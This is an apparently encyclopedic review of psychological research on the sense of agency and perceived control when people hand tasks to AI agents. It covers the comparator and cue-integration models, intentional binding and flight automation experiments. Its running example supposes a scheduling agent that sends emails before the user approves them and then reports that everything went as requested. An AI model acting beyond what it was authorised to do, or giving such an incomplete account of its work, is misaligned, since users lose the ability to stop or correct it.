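# Perceived control and understanding when people delegate tasks to AI systems

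## What it means to feel in charge, and where the feeling comes from

Perceived control is how much control users feel or believe they have over a machine. It matters in aircraft, cars and software because a machine that takes over part of a task also changes what it is like to do the task. AI agents can take over much of a task. They are AI systems that use software tools, such as a calendar or an email account, to carry out a task over several steps with little or no instruction between steps. Delegating to an agent means giving it the authority to carry out the task, including some choices about how. Psychologists call the feeling of being in charge the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

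Suppose a user has to travel at short notice and types one request to an AI agent, asking it to reschedule next week's meetings and write to everyone affected. The agent reads her calendar, compares it with other people's, picks new times, moves the meetings and sends the emails. A few minutes later she finds an empty week and a short summary.

A user's perceived control is how much they feel they are steering the agent. Their actual control is how much their choices determine what the agent does and could stop or correct it. Their understanding of the system is their ability to predict what it will do, explain why it did something and recognise when it is wrong.

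Small changes to the story show that a user can feel in charge, have control or understand the agent without the other two. If the agent sends each email as soon as it finds a free slot, with no way to recall it, and then reports that everything went as requested, the user may feel fully in charge. Yet she could not have stopped any of the emails, and she cannot explain why a client call is now at seven in the morning. If instead the agent holds every email as a draft until she approves it, and she can undo any move with one click, she controls every change. But having to review forty drafts from a system she does not understand may leave her feeling that she is not in charge. If she is the engineer who built the agent, she knows that it favours early slots and overlooks private calendars, and she would spot its mistakes at once. But if her employer runs it on her account without a stop button,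 she can predict what it will do and still be unable to prevent it.

*Rethinking personhood and agency*, a 2026 article on AI and the concept of a person, points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they are the main cause of what happens. *To cheat or not to cheat?*, a 2026 study of undergraduates who use generative AI, similarly distinguishes a student's sense of being able to steer and correct the tool from the checking the student actually does. On this view, a student can rely heavily on the tool and feel fully in control while doing so.

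Interface designers have long treated the feeling of being in charge as worth protecting in its own right. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has kept a short list of design rules since 1985, and the seventh concerns control. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, quote it from the 2004 edition of Shneiderman's textbook with Catherine Plaisant: users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge of the system". In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, Shneiderman (2016) writes that experienced users want to be in charge of "the interface" instead. The difference matters little for a word processor, but it matters for an agent because a chat window can answer every message promptly while the system behind it moves the wrong meetings. Both wordings describe a wish for a *sense* of control, which a designer could in principle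 satisfy without giving the user any more control, though how easily depends on what produces that sense.

### The comparator model

One explanation began as a theory of how the brain controls movement, and Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, describe how psychologists extended it to the feeling of control. Take a user who reschedules a meeting by hand, dragging a block across the screen from Tuesday to Thursday. The brain sends a motor command to the arm and keeps a copy of it, the efference copy. An internal model uses the copy to predict what the user is about to see and feel: the hand sliding to the right and the block sliding with it. Then the real sensations arrive, and the brain compares the two:

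prediction error = predicted effect − observed effect

The brain registers the event as self-caused if the error is close to zero, but if the error is large, it registers an outside cause and the sense of agency weakens or disappears.

Experiments with distorted feedback support the model. In a typical task, people move a joystick and watch a virtual hand on a screen. When the experimenters rotate the hand's path, participants are more likely to attribute the movement to someone else, and their sense of agency falls in proportion to the mismatch. Delaying the picture has a similar effect.

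The model does not easily explain why people sometimes feel agency without having moved. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) discusses a "helping hands" experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would be. When participants also heard each movement announced in advance, they reported a high degree of agency over the movements. They had most likely sent no motor command, so there was no efference copy from which to make a detailed prediction. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) describes work by Desmurget and colleagues in which electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex made surgical patients report that they had moved. The researchers could detect no movement, so there was nothing to compare.

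An objection from Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, matters more for delegation. They distinguish agency over one's own movements from agency over outside events. They argue that the comparator model grew out of research on the sensory consequences of movement, whereas the standard experiments measure agency over outside events. Almost everything the user of a scheduling agent cares about is an outside event. Her brain can predict the feel of the keys as she types her request, but it has no motor command from which to predict an email the agent sends to a client.

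### Thought as the apparent cause

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) propose a rival account that doesn't rely on motor signals. They argue that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, getting the idea that a certain limb is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again, most people would begin to feel that they were moving the limb. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people make the same inference about their own arms and legs when they think of a movement and the movement follows.

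Their account sets three conditions for feeling that we caused an action. The thought must come before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency), and be its only obvious cause (exclusivity). For example, if you think of a tree moving and it then moves, you won't feel that you moved it if you see a lumberjack shaking it.

Priority also requires the right interval between thought and act. Someone who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it days later will probably not experience the act as willed. Wegner and Wheatley offer two estimates of the longest interval that would work, though they had measured neither for the experience of will. One is about three seconds, roughly the time after which attention wanders. The other is about thirty seconds, the time for which people can hold an item in memory without rehearsing it.

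Exclusivity applies most directly to work shared with a machine. In experiments by Wegner and Fuller, which Wegner and Wheatley summarise, the presence of a plausible second agent was enough to make students give away part of the credit for their own answers. The students rested their fingers under a partner's and tried to sense the partner's "unconscious" muscle movements while answering easy yes-or-no questions. They answered 87% correctly. The partner was an actor who heard no questions, so the correct answers must have come from the students' own knowledge, yet they credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers.

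Wegner and Wheatley's own experiment tested the opposite error, in which people claim an action that somebody else performed. Fifty-one students each shared a computer mouse with an actor posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board on top of the mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty toys, stopping every thirty seconds or so. The student heard occasional words, such as "swan", through headphones. On four trials, the actor had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy. The student heard that toy's name thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Each student then rated every stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

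The forced stops received an average rating of 52, compared with 56 for the stops that the actor left to the student. Ratings of the forced stops were higher when the word came one or five seconds beforehand than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. The students had not simply drifted towards the toys they heard named. When the actor exerted no force, they stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a named toy, compared with 7.83 centimetres when the word named nothing in the picture.

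The result is weaker than its reputation might suggest. A rating of 52 is in the middle of the scale, so it doesn't indicate a strong sense of having acted. Many forced stops failed for practical reasons, leaving only eight students with usable ratings at all four intervals, and the effect of timing was statistically significant by only a modest margin. The experiment does show that people sharing a device can be poor judges of who moved it. Magicians rely on a similar weakness when they steer a spectator's "free" choice of card.

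Synofzik and colleagues object that an inference made after the event would come too late for ordinary perception, which must distinguish self-caused sensations from others as they arrive. They add that even crickets can tell their own sounds from others, presumably without reasoning about causes.

### How the mind weighs the cues

According to *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, experiments have found both processes in the same people, though psychologists once assumed that the two accounts excluded each other. One experiment used intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. When a key press was likely to produce a tone, people perceived the press as closer to the expected tone even on trials when no tone came, so prediction alone was enough to cause the shift. When the tone was less likely,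 the shift appeared only if the tone sounded.

Theories of cue integration combine the two accounts. Moore and Fletcher borrow the idea from research on perception, where people who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely mainly on sight, and shift towards touch when an experimenter blurs the picture. The rule is an average in which reliable cues count for more:

combined estimate = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

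w₁ = (1/σ₁²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here σ² is the variance of a cue, or how much it scatters from one occasion to the next, and 1/σ² is its reliability. The weight w₂ has the same form with the subscripts swapped.

An invented case makes the rule concrete. A user drags a meeting to a new day on a calendar that a colleague is also editing. Let 1 stand for "I moved it" and 0 for "somebody else did". The match between hand and screen gives a motor cue of 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. The colleague's name flashing beside the block gives an outside cue of 0.3 with a variance of 0.04. The reliabilities are 100 and 25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

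0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The user feels that she moved it. Now let a poor connection make the screen lag and jump, which raises the variance of the motor cue to 0.16 and cuts its reliability to 6.25. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Both cues have the same values as before. Only the reliability of one has changed, and the user now doubts that she moved the block.

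Moore and Fletcher's fuller version is Bayesian and adds a prior, the expectation a person brings to the situation. The probability that "I did it", given the cues, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of each cue if I did it. This assumes that the cues are independent, which Moore and Fletcher concede will not always hold. A strong prior can outweigh the cues, so somebody who has always run her own calendar will tend to suppose that changes in it are hers.

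The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which people heard a sound that matched the effect a movement was about to produce. The sound altered their experience of both voluntary movements and movements imposed by an outside force, but it had more influence on the imposed ones, which lacked the motor cue. Synofzik and colleagues, who also defend cue integration, warn that the experiment measured intentional binding, which may reflect beliefs about causes in general. Moore and Fletcher call the evidence for their own theory indirect, and suggest varying the reliability of two agency cues separately, as researchers have done with sight and touch. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a review from October 2026, still presents cue integration as the account that brings the comparator model and apparent mental causation together.

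### Ease of choosing

Part of the feeling of being in charge arises before an action's effect appears. Chambon and colleagues review experiments in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a patch of colour then appeared. Another arrow flashed just before the visible one, too briefly for anyone to notice. When the two arrows pointed the same way, people found it easier to select the key and later reported more control over the colours that followed, even though the colours were no more predictable on those trials.

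Chambon and Haggard tested whether people felt more control simply because they noticed they had responded faster. They lengthened a pause between the stimuli, which reverses the usual effect, so that a matching hidden arrow slows people down and causes more errors. Participants still felt more control on the matching trials, so the feeling came from ease of selection rather than speed. Chambon and colleagues call this extra feeling of control an illusion, because the link between key and colour never varied. They also think it is a sensible habit, since people who know at once what to do are usually in situations they have mastered.

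Difficulty in choosing an action reduces the feeling of control much less than seeing the action go wrong. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017) had 23 students play a computer game in which they caught falling letters with a cursor. Visual noise that made the letters harder to identify, and so made it harder to choose where to go, lowered ratings of control by about 6 points out of 100. Adding random movement to the cursor lowered them by about 50. Difficulty in choosing mattered mainly when the cursor followed the mouse accurately, as the visual noise then lowered ratings by more than 9 points, compared with fewer than 3 when the cursor also moved randomly.

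### Feeling, judgement and Kong's three levels

Someone asked "Did you feel in control?" could answer from a feeling or from a judgement. Synofzik and colleagues distinguish the *feeling of agency*, an automatic sense of whether one caused an event, from the *judgement of agency*, a belief about who caused it. The judgement normally builds on the feeling, but it also draws on background knowledge, the setting and social norms. If a person hears a crash and nobody else is in the room, she may conclude that she knocked something over, even if she didn't feel herself do it. They argue that, of the older theories, the comparator model explains the feeling and Wegner's account explains the judgement.

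The user of the scheduling agent probably doesn't feel that she is moving the meetings as she watches them move on her screen. But if a colleague asks that evening who rescheduled everything, she may well say "I did" and mean it. The opposite can also happen. She clicks "approve", the calendar updates at once, and she feels that she made the change. Then she reads the log and finds that the agent had sent the emails ten minutes earlier.

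*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes three levels of the sense of agency. *Decision-level agency* is the experience of originating and committing to a choice, even if no movement follows. *Action-level agency* is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement, and *outcome-level agency* is the experience of causing an effect in the world. Most research has examined outcomes and some has examined movements, but Kong describes work on decisions as "almost absent".

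Kong thinks the gap matters because generative AI is involved while people are still deciding what to do. A book also influences its reader, but a chatbot adapts to each reply and so affects which options stand out, how the trade-offs look and which reasons seem coherent. A person may then carry out the action freely and see the expected result, even though much of the intention came from the chatbot. Kong separates the question "Who pressed the button?" from "Who formed the intention?"

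In the rescheduling example, the user pressed the keys, so she had full action-level agency, but that matters little here. She also decided that the week should be free, while the agent decided that the budget review could wait longer than the staff lunch and how warmly to apologise to a client. If the agent had asked whether to drop the Tuesday meeting altogether and she had agreed, she would have made the decision, but the idea would have been the agent's. She could experience the outcome the same way whether she made a choice herself, approved the agent's suggestion, or left the choice to the agent.

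Kong's article is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it makes five predictions. One is that suggestions from an AI will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency and leave outcome measures unchanged. Kong proposes to test this by comparing choices that people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an AI has strongly suggested them. Until somebody runs such a study, we can't rule out that people experience an adopted suggestion as entirely their own decision, which would make them less likely to notice the AI's influence.

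### What an agent removes and what it leaves

An agent removes the motor cue almost completely, because no movement the user makes corresponds to any particular change in the calendar. It also lengthens the delay between thought and action. By Wegner and Wheatley's more generous estimate, a thought can count as the cause of an action that follows within thirty seconds, but an agent may still be working several minutes after the request. The agent is also an obvious rival cause. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of human–machine interaction, adds that automated systems reduce the user's involvement and often make the next event harder to predict.

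Several cues that support the user's sense of control remain. Her intention came before everything the agent did. Typing the request was easy, and that ease should add a little to her sense of control if the hidden-arrow results extend from key presses to sentences, which those experiments did not test. It may add more than usual, because the agent spared her the awkward choices between her colleagues' convenience. The calendar and the email account are also hers, so she is already inclined to think "I did it".

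The result also fits her intention, and delegation makes that fit easier to achieve. Someone who drags a calendar block to Thursday at ten has an intention that only one result can match. "Clear my week" matches any calendar with an empty week, including one in which the agent has put all the difficult meetings on the same afternoon. Limerick and colleagues report work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement did not affect people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. Good results can also make people feel more in control. In experiments that the 2022 review describes, people had this feeling when a computer improved their performance by ignoring their mistaken commands.

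If cue integration is right, a user who loses the motor cue should still have some sense of agency, because she should rely more on the remaining cues: her prior intention, its broad match with the result, how well things turned out and what the screen displays. The experiments behind the theory mostly concern key presses and hand movements, many lasting less than a second, so applying it to a task of several minutes is an extrapolation. None of the remaining cues depends on whether the user could have stopped the agent or knows how it chose the times. If the agent sent a client the wrong date, she could go on feeling in charge until the client wrote back.

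## How perceived control is measured, and what the measures miss

A researcher can ask the user of the scheduling agent whether she feels in charge. Her answer will probably be a judgement, and it may depend more on how the week turned out than on how it felt to delegate the scheduling. To measure the immediate feeling, psychologists look for signs of it that people give unintentionally, most often intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect. Researchers call a rating an explicit measure and binding an implicit one. When they report that a design lowers the sense of agency, they may mean that people chose a lower number on a scale, or that a gap of a quarter of a second seemed slightly longer.

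### Timing a press and a beep

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced binding as a measure in 2002. They adapted a clock that the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had used to study when people become conscious of intending to move. The Libet clock is a small dial on a screen with a hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. Participants watch the hand, then report where it was pointing when something happened.

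Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, brought the method to research on interfaces. It takes four blocks of trials. In the action baseline, the participant presses a button whenever she likes, nothing follows, and she reports when she pressed it. In the active version of that block, the press causes a beep and she again reports the time of the press. For the outcome baseline, the computer plays a beep by itself and she reports when she heard it. In the remaining block she presses the button, the beep follows, and she reports the time of the beep. Every report has an error:

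error = perceived time − actual time

A positive error means that the event seemed to happen later than it did. The baselines capture the ordinary mistakes people make in reading a moving clock, and subtraction removes them:

action binding = active action error − baseline action error

outcome binding = baseline outcome error − active outcome error

total binding = action binding + outcome binding

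The outcome subtraction runs the other way round because the beep should seem to come earlier, towards the press.

In their first experiment, Coyle and colleagues compared pressing a key on a keypad with tapping one's own forearm, where a contact microphone picked up the tap. Either action caused a beep 250 milliseconds later. Each participant completed 40 trials in every block for both kinds of input, which made 320 trials in about 70 minutes. The researchers excluded three of the 21 participants, two because the microphone had not worked properly and one who had misunderstood the instructions. The other 18 produced these averages, in milliseconds (small discrepancies come from rounding):

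| | Button | Tap on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Action error, baseline | −4.10 | 3.43 |
| Action error, active | 2.71 | 33.08 |
| Action binding | 6.81 | 29.66 |
| Outcome error, baseline | 16.46 | 14.28 |
| Outcome error, active | −19.64 | −65.54 |
| Outcome binding | 36.11 | 79.82 |
| **Total binding** | **42.92** | **109.47** |

With clock-reading errors removed, the 250-millisecond gap seemed to last about 207 milliseconds after a button press and about 141 after a tap on the arm. Fifteen of the 18 people showed more binding, meaning the gap seemed shorter, with the tap. Coyle and colleagues concluded that people feel more agency when their own skin is the input device.

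*Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication with 21 people that added a laptop touchpad to test whether the difference came from tapping rather than pressing. Total binding was 96 milliseconds for the arm, 54 for the button and 41 for the touchpad, so tapping was not the explanation. The timing result is solid, but someone who taps her own arm feels the tap in the arm as well as in the finger, and neither experiment separates that extra sensation from a stronger feeling of control.

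The clock occupies the participant's eyes, which rules it out for most tasks on a screen. Interval estimation avoids the problem. The participant acts, something happens after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and she estimates the delay in milliseconds:

interval error = estimated interval − actual interval

If the delay was 400 milliseconds and a participant estimates 350, the error is −50. A lower error counts as more binding. Some researchers instead ask participants to reproduce the delay by holding down a key, then subtract the actual delay in the same way. The method needs only one block for each condition, but Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust than the clock method, and it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted. People also misjudge short delays they did not cause, so researchers need to compare an error of −50 with the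 error in another condition to interpret it. Much of the dispute over binding concerns which condition to use for that comparison.

### Asking people, after the task and during it

Rating scales take less effort and work with any task. Bergström and colleagues used three items on control after a simple computer game. People rated how much they agreed with "It felt like I was in control of the movements during the task", how much control they had felt, and how much it had felt as though their press or tap caused the spacecraft to shoot. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, asked "How much did you feel responsible for the yellow color change", with answers marked on a line from "not at all" to "a lot".

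These questions measure different things. The user of the scheduling agent could agree that she caused the meetings to move and is responsible for the result, but say she didn't feel in control of anything. Combining the answers into a single "agency score" may hide this difference.

A rating after the task also reduces the whole experience to one number. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that extend people's mental abilities. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, they argue that after-the-fact scales and interviews miss quick changes within a task. Two recent studies have tried to track the sense of agency while people work.

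One comes from assistive robotics. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick, while the robot computed its own straight path to the same object. The arm followed a mixture of the two commands:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot chooses the direction alone. The *disagreement angle* is the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes:

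θ = arctan2(|executed × user|, executed · user)

Here × and · denote the cross product and dot product of the two commands. Suppose the user pushes forwards while the robot's command is to go right with equal strength. The arm veers 18 degrees from the user's direction at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at α = 0.5, and 90 degrees at α = 1.

Participants also rated four statements, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Average angles were larger on trials that people rated below the midpoint of the scale. Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot could monitor the angle and adjust its help before the user feels overruled. They expect the angle to measure only the immediate feeling of agency, because it resembles the mismatch between predicted and observed movement in the comparator model.

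The angle can be low even when the user has very little control, which matters for delegation. If she happens to push towards the object, the angle is zero at every value of α, including the one at which her steering has no influence on the arm's direction. The measure also requires a continuous command in the same units as the machine's movement, which a typed request doesn't provide.

Villa and colleagues analysed recordings of electrical brain activity from 27 people who played the Columbia Card Task, a test of risk-taking, once with what they believed was an AI assistant and once without. Activity in the alpha and low beta frequency bands differed between the two conditions, with more beta activity when people thought the AI was helping. Villa and colleagues propose such recordings as a continuous measure of perceived agency. But these frequency bands are not specific to agency, and believing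 that an AI is helping could also change how hard people concentrate or how much risk they expect. To show that the signal follows the feeling of control, researchers would have to vary that feeling while holding attention and effort steady.

### Does binding measure agency?

The case for binding rested on a comparison between voluntary and involuntary movements. Haggard and colleagues found that a voluntary press and the beep seemed closer together in time, but when they made a participant's finger twitch using magnetic stimulation of the brain, the twitch and the beep seemed further apart. Since the finger moved in both cases, it was natural to attribute the difference to intention.

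A voluntary press also differs from a twitch in other ways. People know when they are about to press, and they believe that the press causes the beep. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that this belief produces the binding. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on how magicians steer people's choices, cites Buehner's finding that binding also occurs when the cause is mechanical. In 2015, Buehner repeated the original clock experiment, replacing the magnetic twitch with a machine that pressed the key. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses but still occurred.

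On this view, the brain perceives any events it takes to be cause and effect as closer together in time. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the researchers who tested the idea, calls this causal binding and suggests there may be nothing special about intentions. The paper *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) reports the test, which took place in virtual reality. People pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it with movements recorded from their own earlier presses, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, and weaker when the button moved alone. In a follow-up, people still reported more agency over their own presses than over the recorded ones.

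Moving one's own hand differs from watching a hand move in more than intention, because only the person who moves feels the movement. In *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (2023; journal version 2024), Kong, Aberkane and colleagues separated intention from this feeling with three kinds of trigger. Participants pressed a key when they chose, or an experimenter sitting behind the monitor pushed their finger onto it, or they heard a tone and did nothing. A cross disappeared from the screen shortly before each trigger, so that people could anticipate all three about equally well. A tone followed each trigger after 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds.

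The 43 participants estimated the delay at 287 milliseconds on average after a voluntary press, 303 after a passive one and 336 after a tone. In a second experiment, with another 43 people and a light bulb in place of the final tone, the average estimates were 245, 238 and 274 milliseconds, in the same order. The true average was 450 milliseconds in every condition, so participants underestimated the delay substantially even when they had only listened or watched.

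Kong and colleagues used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They took a factor above 3 as evidence for an effect of intention and one below a third as evidence against it. For voluntary against passive presses, the factor was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light, which is evidence against an effect. Both kinds of press gave shorter estimates than the external trigger, though the evidence was also inconclusive for passive presses followed by a tone. Kong and colleagues conclude that bodily sensations and the ability to predict the trigger shorten the estimates.

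The experiments had flaws, including a programming error that changed the timing of the external trigger for some participants. With those participants excluded, the tone experiment also counted against an effect of intention. A more important limit is that Kong and colleagues based the effect size they expected on an earlier study, which had reported binding of up to 122.5 milliseconds. If they had expected a typical effect below about 57 milliseconds, even the light-bulb result would have been inconclusive. Intention may still shorten the interval slightly, but by much less than the older literature implied.

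Gutzeit and colleagues had people press a key in both conditions and varied only whether they felt responsible for what followed. The screen showed four small shapes, two that stayed white and two that kept changing colour at random. On some trials people pressed a key for a white shape, which turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. On others they pressed a key for a flickering shape, and after the same delay the flickering pair changed colour one last time, which looked like another random change. The 40 participants rated their responsibility at an average of 79 out of 100 for the yellow shapes and 26 for the flickering ones. Their errors in estimating the delay were almost identical, at −131 and −143 milliseconds, and a Bayes factor of about 7 favoured no difference.

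The same team had first run the experiment with a conventional comparison, in which people pressed nothing and watched a shape appear and change colour. They found the familiar effect, with errors of −149 milliseconds when people acted and −79 when they watched. The effect disappeared when both conditions included a press.

The press did trigger the last change of the flickering shapes, and a rating of 26 may still reflect some feeling of agency. Gutzeit and colleagues therefore looked separately at the ten people who rated those shapes lowest, who averaged 5 out of 100 for them and 90 for the yellow ones. The errors still didn't differ, although ten people provide only weak evidence. The result is also a problem for Buehner's account, because binding was the same even though people believed they had caused one colour change and not the other. Gutzeit and colleagues suspect that a simpler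 process groups any events belonging to the same episode.

### The defence of binding

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defend the original interpretation with a replication of Suzuki and colleagues' study. They suspected that the earlier study had missed a real difference because its participants' estimates drifted towards the middle of the range, as estimates of time often do. They therefore presented each delay in a separate block, which should reduce the drift. Their 26 participants estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when the button moved by itself and 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. The Bayes factor for a difference between pressing the button and watching the virtual hand press it was above 3,000.

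The suspected drift does not explain the conflict, though. Wiesing and Zimmermann again found more binding for active presses when they returned to randomly ordered delays, and a direct replication also failed to reproduce the original result. Some other difference between the two laboratories must be responsible, possibly the virtual hand. Suzuki and colleagues replayed each person's own movements, while Wiesing and Zimmermann showed everyone the same ten recordings. Wiesing and Zimmermann's findings cast doubt on the claim that watching a hand produces as much binding as moving one's own. They do not rebut Kong and colleagues, because people who watch a virtual hand lack both the intention to move and the sensation of moving, whereas the passive finger press held that sensation constant.

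Other defenders accept that causation matters but argue that binding can still be relevant to agency. Gutzeit and colleagues attribute to Hoerl and colleagues the view that a voluntary action may be a special case of a cause. Toida describes Tanaka's more exact 2024 proposal, which treats binding as Bayesian causal inference. In this model, the brain starts with an estimate of how likely it is that the press and the beep share a cause. It combines this with the delay it registered, the uncertainty about when each event happened, and an expectation of how quickly such an effect should follow. The more probable a common cause is, the more the brain adjusts the two times to fit a single sequence, and the shorter the interval seems. The model accounted for the estimates of several observers, but not all observers followed the same strategy.

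This account can explain many conflicting results, since a passive press, a machine or a convincing virtual hand could each raise the probability of a common cause by a different amount. It explains the flickering-shapes result less well, unless the brain's estimate of a common cause differs from the one people report. It also means that if one interface produces more binding than another, the reason may be a clearer link between press and response or a more precise signal of when the press occurred. The skin-tap result in Coyle and colleagues' experiment can be read this way. To attribute such a difference to agency, a researcher would first have to match the two interfaces for movement, touch and predictability, which few comparisons of real interfaces can do.

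### When timing and ratings disagree

If binding and ratings both measured the sense of agency, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. Bergström and colleagues report that Dewey and Knoblich found no such correlation in 2014. Binding also did not correlate with another implicit measure, sensory attenuation, which is the tendency for self-produced sensations to feel weaker. Results from other laboratories vary. Berberian and colleagues found a correlation between binding and ratings in a study of flight automation, while Didion and colleagues found that the features of an AI-generated image that affected binding differed from those that affected ratings.

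Implicit agency and explicit responsibility can move in opposite directions. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an online task in which people had to stop a shape, either alone or beside an artificial partner. With the partner present, they felt less responsible for the outcome, yet the time between their action and its result seemed shorter. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), a study of moral choices made with an AI's advice, also reports a rise in implicit agency and a fall in explicit responsibility. In that study, implicit agency rose in morally difficult situations, while explicit responsibility fell when the AI was involved, so the two findings do not strictly conflict.

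A common explanation is that binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement. Synofzik and colleagues' theory allows the feeling and the judgement to differ, so it permits the Bobby result. But the explanation assumes that binding measures a feeling of agency, which is the point in dispute. If agreement between the measures supports binding and disagreement only shows that there are two levels, no pattern of results could count against binding as a measure of agency.

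Ratings have their own validity problem, as Bergström and colleagues showed in their second experiment. In a three-minute game, 42 people used one press or tap to fire a single bullet at each passing UFO. Everyone played with the button, the touchpad and their own arm, and rated each. If ratings followed binding, the arm should have scored highest. It scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions about control, but it did not score higher than the button on any of them, and the button scored higher on the question about the degree of control.

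People also did better with the button, hitting 96% of the targets compared with 92% with either of the others, and the game displayed their hit rate as they played. Across the experiment, people with higher hit rates gave higher ratings for degree of control, ease of use, and how practical and predictable the device was. The correlation with control was modest (r = 0.22), and hit rate was not significantly correlated with answers to the question about whether the press caused the shot. So answers to a general question about control seem to depend partly on success, and about three extra misses in three minutes may have been enough to affect them.

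The binding scores came from different people in the earlier experiment, so Bergström and colleagues could not check whether individuals who showed more binding also gave higher ratings. In their data, the measures appear to agree if only the arm and the touchpad are compared, but to disagree if only the arm and the button are compared.

### Tasks that last minutes or hours

All the binding experiments described here used delays of less than a second and needed a single, well-defined action, repeated dozens of times. Bergström and colleagues point out that the clock method often takes more than 20 minutes per condition and does not suit even ordinary typing or pointing. When an agent works for ten minutes on one request, the user has no interval of this kind to estimate. If she said that the job had taken eight minutes, her error would reflect boredom, distraction and whatever else she did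 in the meantime. A researcher could still time the moment when she clicks "approve" and the calendar changes, but this would at best measure her sense of control over the button press.

Ratings are still usable if researchers specify what they are asking about. A user asked "Did you feel in control?" could answer about the typing, the choice of times or the empty week. Researchers can instead ask separately about the decision, the action and the outcome. For advice from an AI, Toida's distinction between "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" is also useful, because a person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Asking before the results are known, or comparing agents that perform equally well, would reduce the influence of success on the ratings. Asking several times during the job would catch changes that a final rating misses, but each question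 interrupts the user and reminds her to think about control, which may alter her answers.

Researchers can also use an agent's log to count how often the user edited a draft, rejected a proposed time or undid a move. Like the disagreement angle, these counts track the distance between what the user wanted and what the machine did. They also share its limitation, because a user who approves forty drafts unread produces the same log as one who reads them all and finds nothing to change. Toida similarly argues that people's choices can show that something influenced them, but not whether they experienced the choices as their own. Researchers therefore need to collect ratings alongside logs, and perhaps plant a few errors to find out whether the user was checking.

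Even a perfect measure of perceived control would not show whether a user could have stopped an agent from sending emails. To find out, a researcher has to let the agent start sending them and ask the user to stop it.

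## How perceived control changes as the machine does more

In some experiments, people felt less in control with each additional part of a task they handed to a machine. In others, they felt more in control when a computer helped them, even though it ignored about half of their commands.

### Handing over one step at a time

The best-known evidence that automation weakens perceived control comes from a flight simulator experiment. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying. Participants watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to put it into effect. A green light and a short sound marked the button press. After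 a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was over.

The computer always detected the conflict. It also took over one more of the three steps at each higher level of automation:

| Level | Chooses heading | Sets heading | Presses button | Interval that participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person | Button press to message |
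| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person | Button press to message |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person | Button press to message |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Green light and sound to message |

Participants completed nine trials at each level of automation and estimated the interval after each trial. At the end of each set of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With every step the computer took over, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures across the four levels for each person, and the average correlation was −0.84. This doesn't show that the measures reflect the same experience, because any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points.

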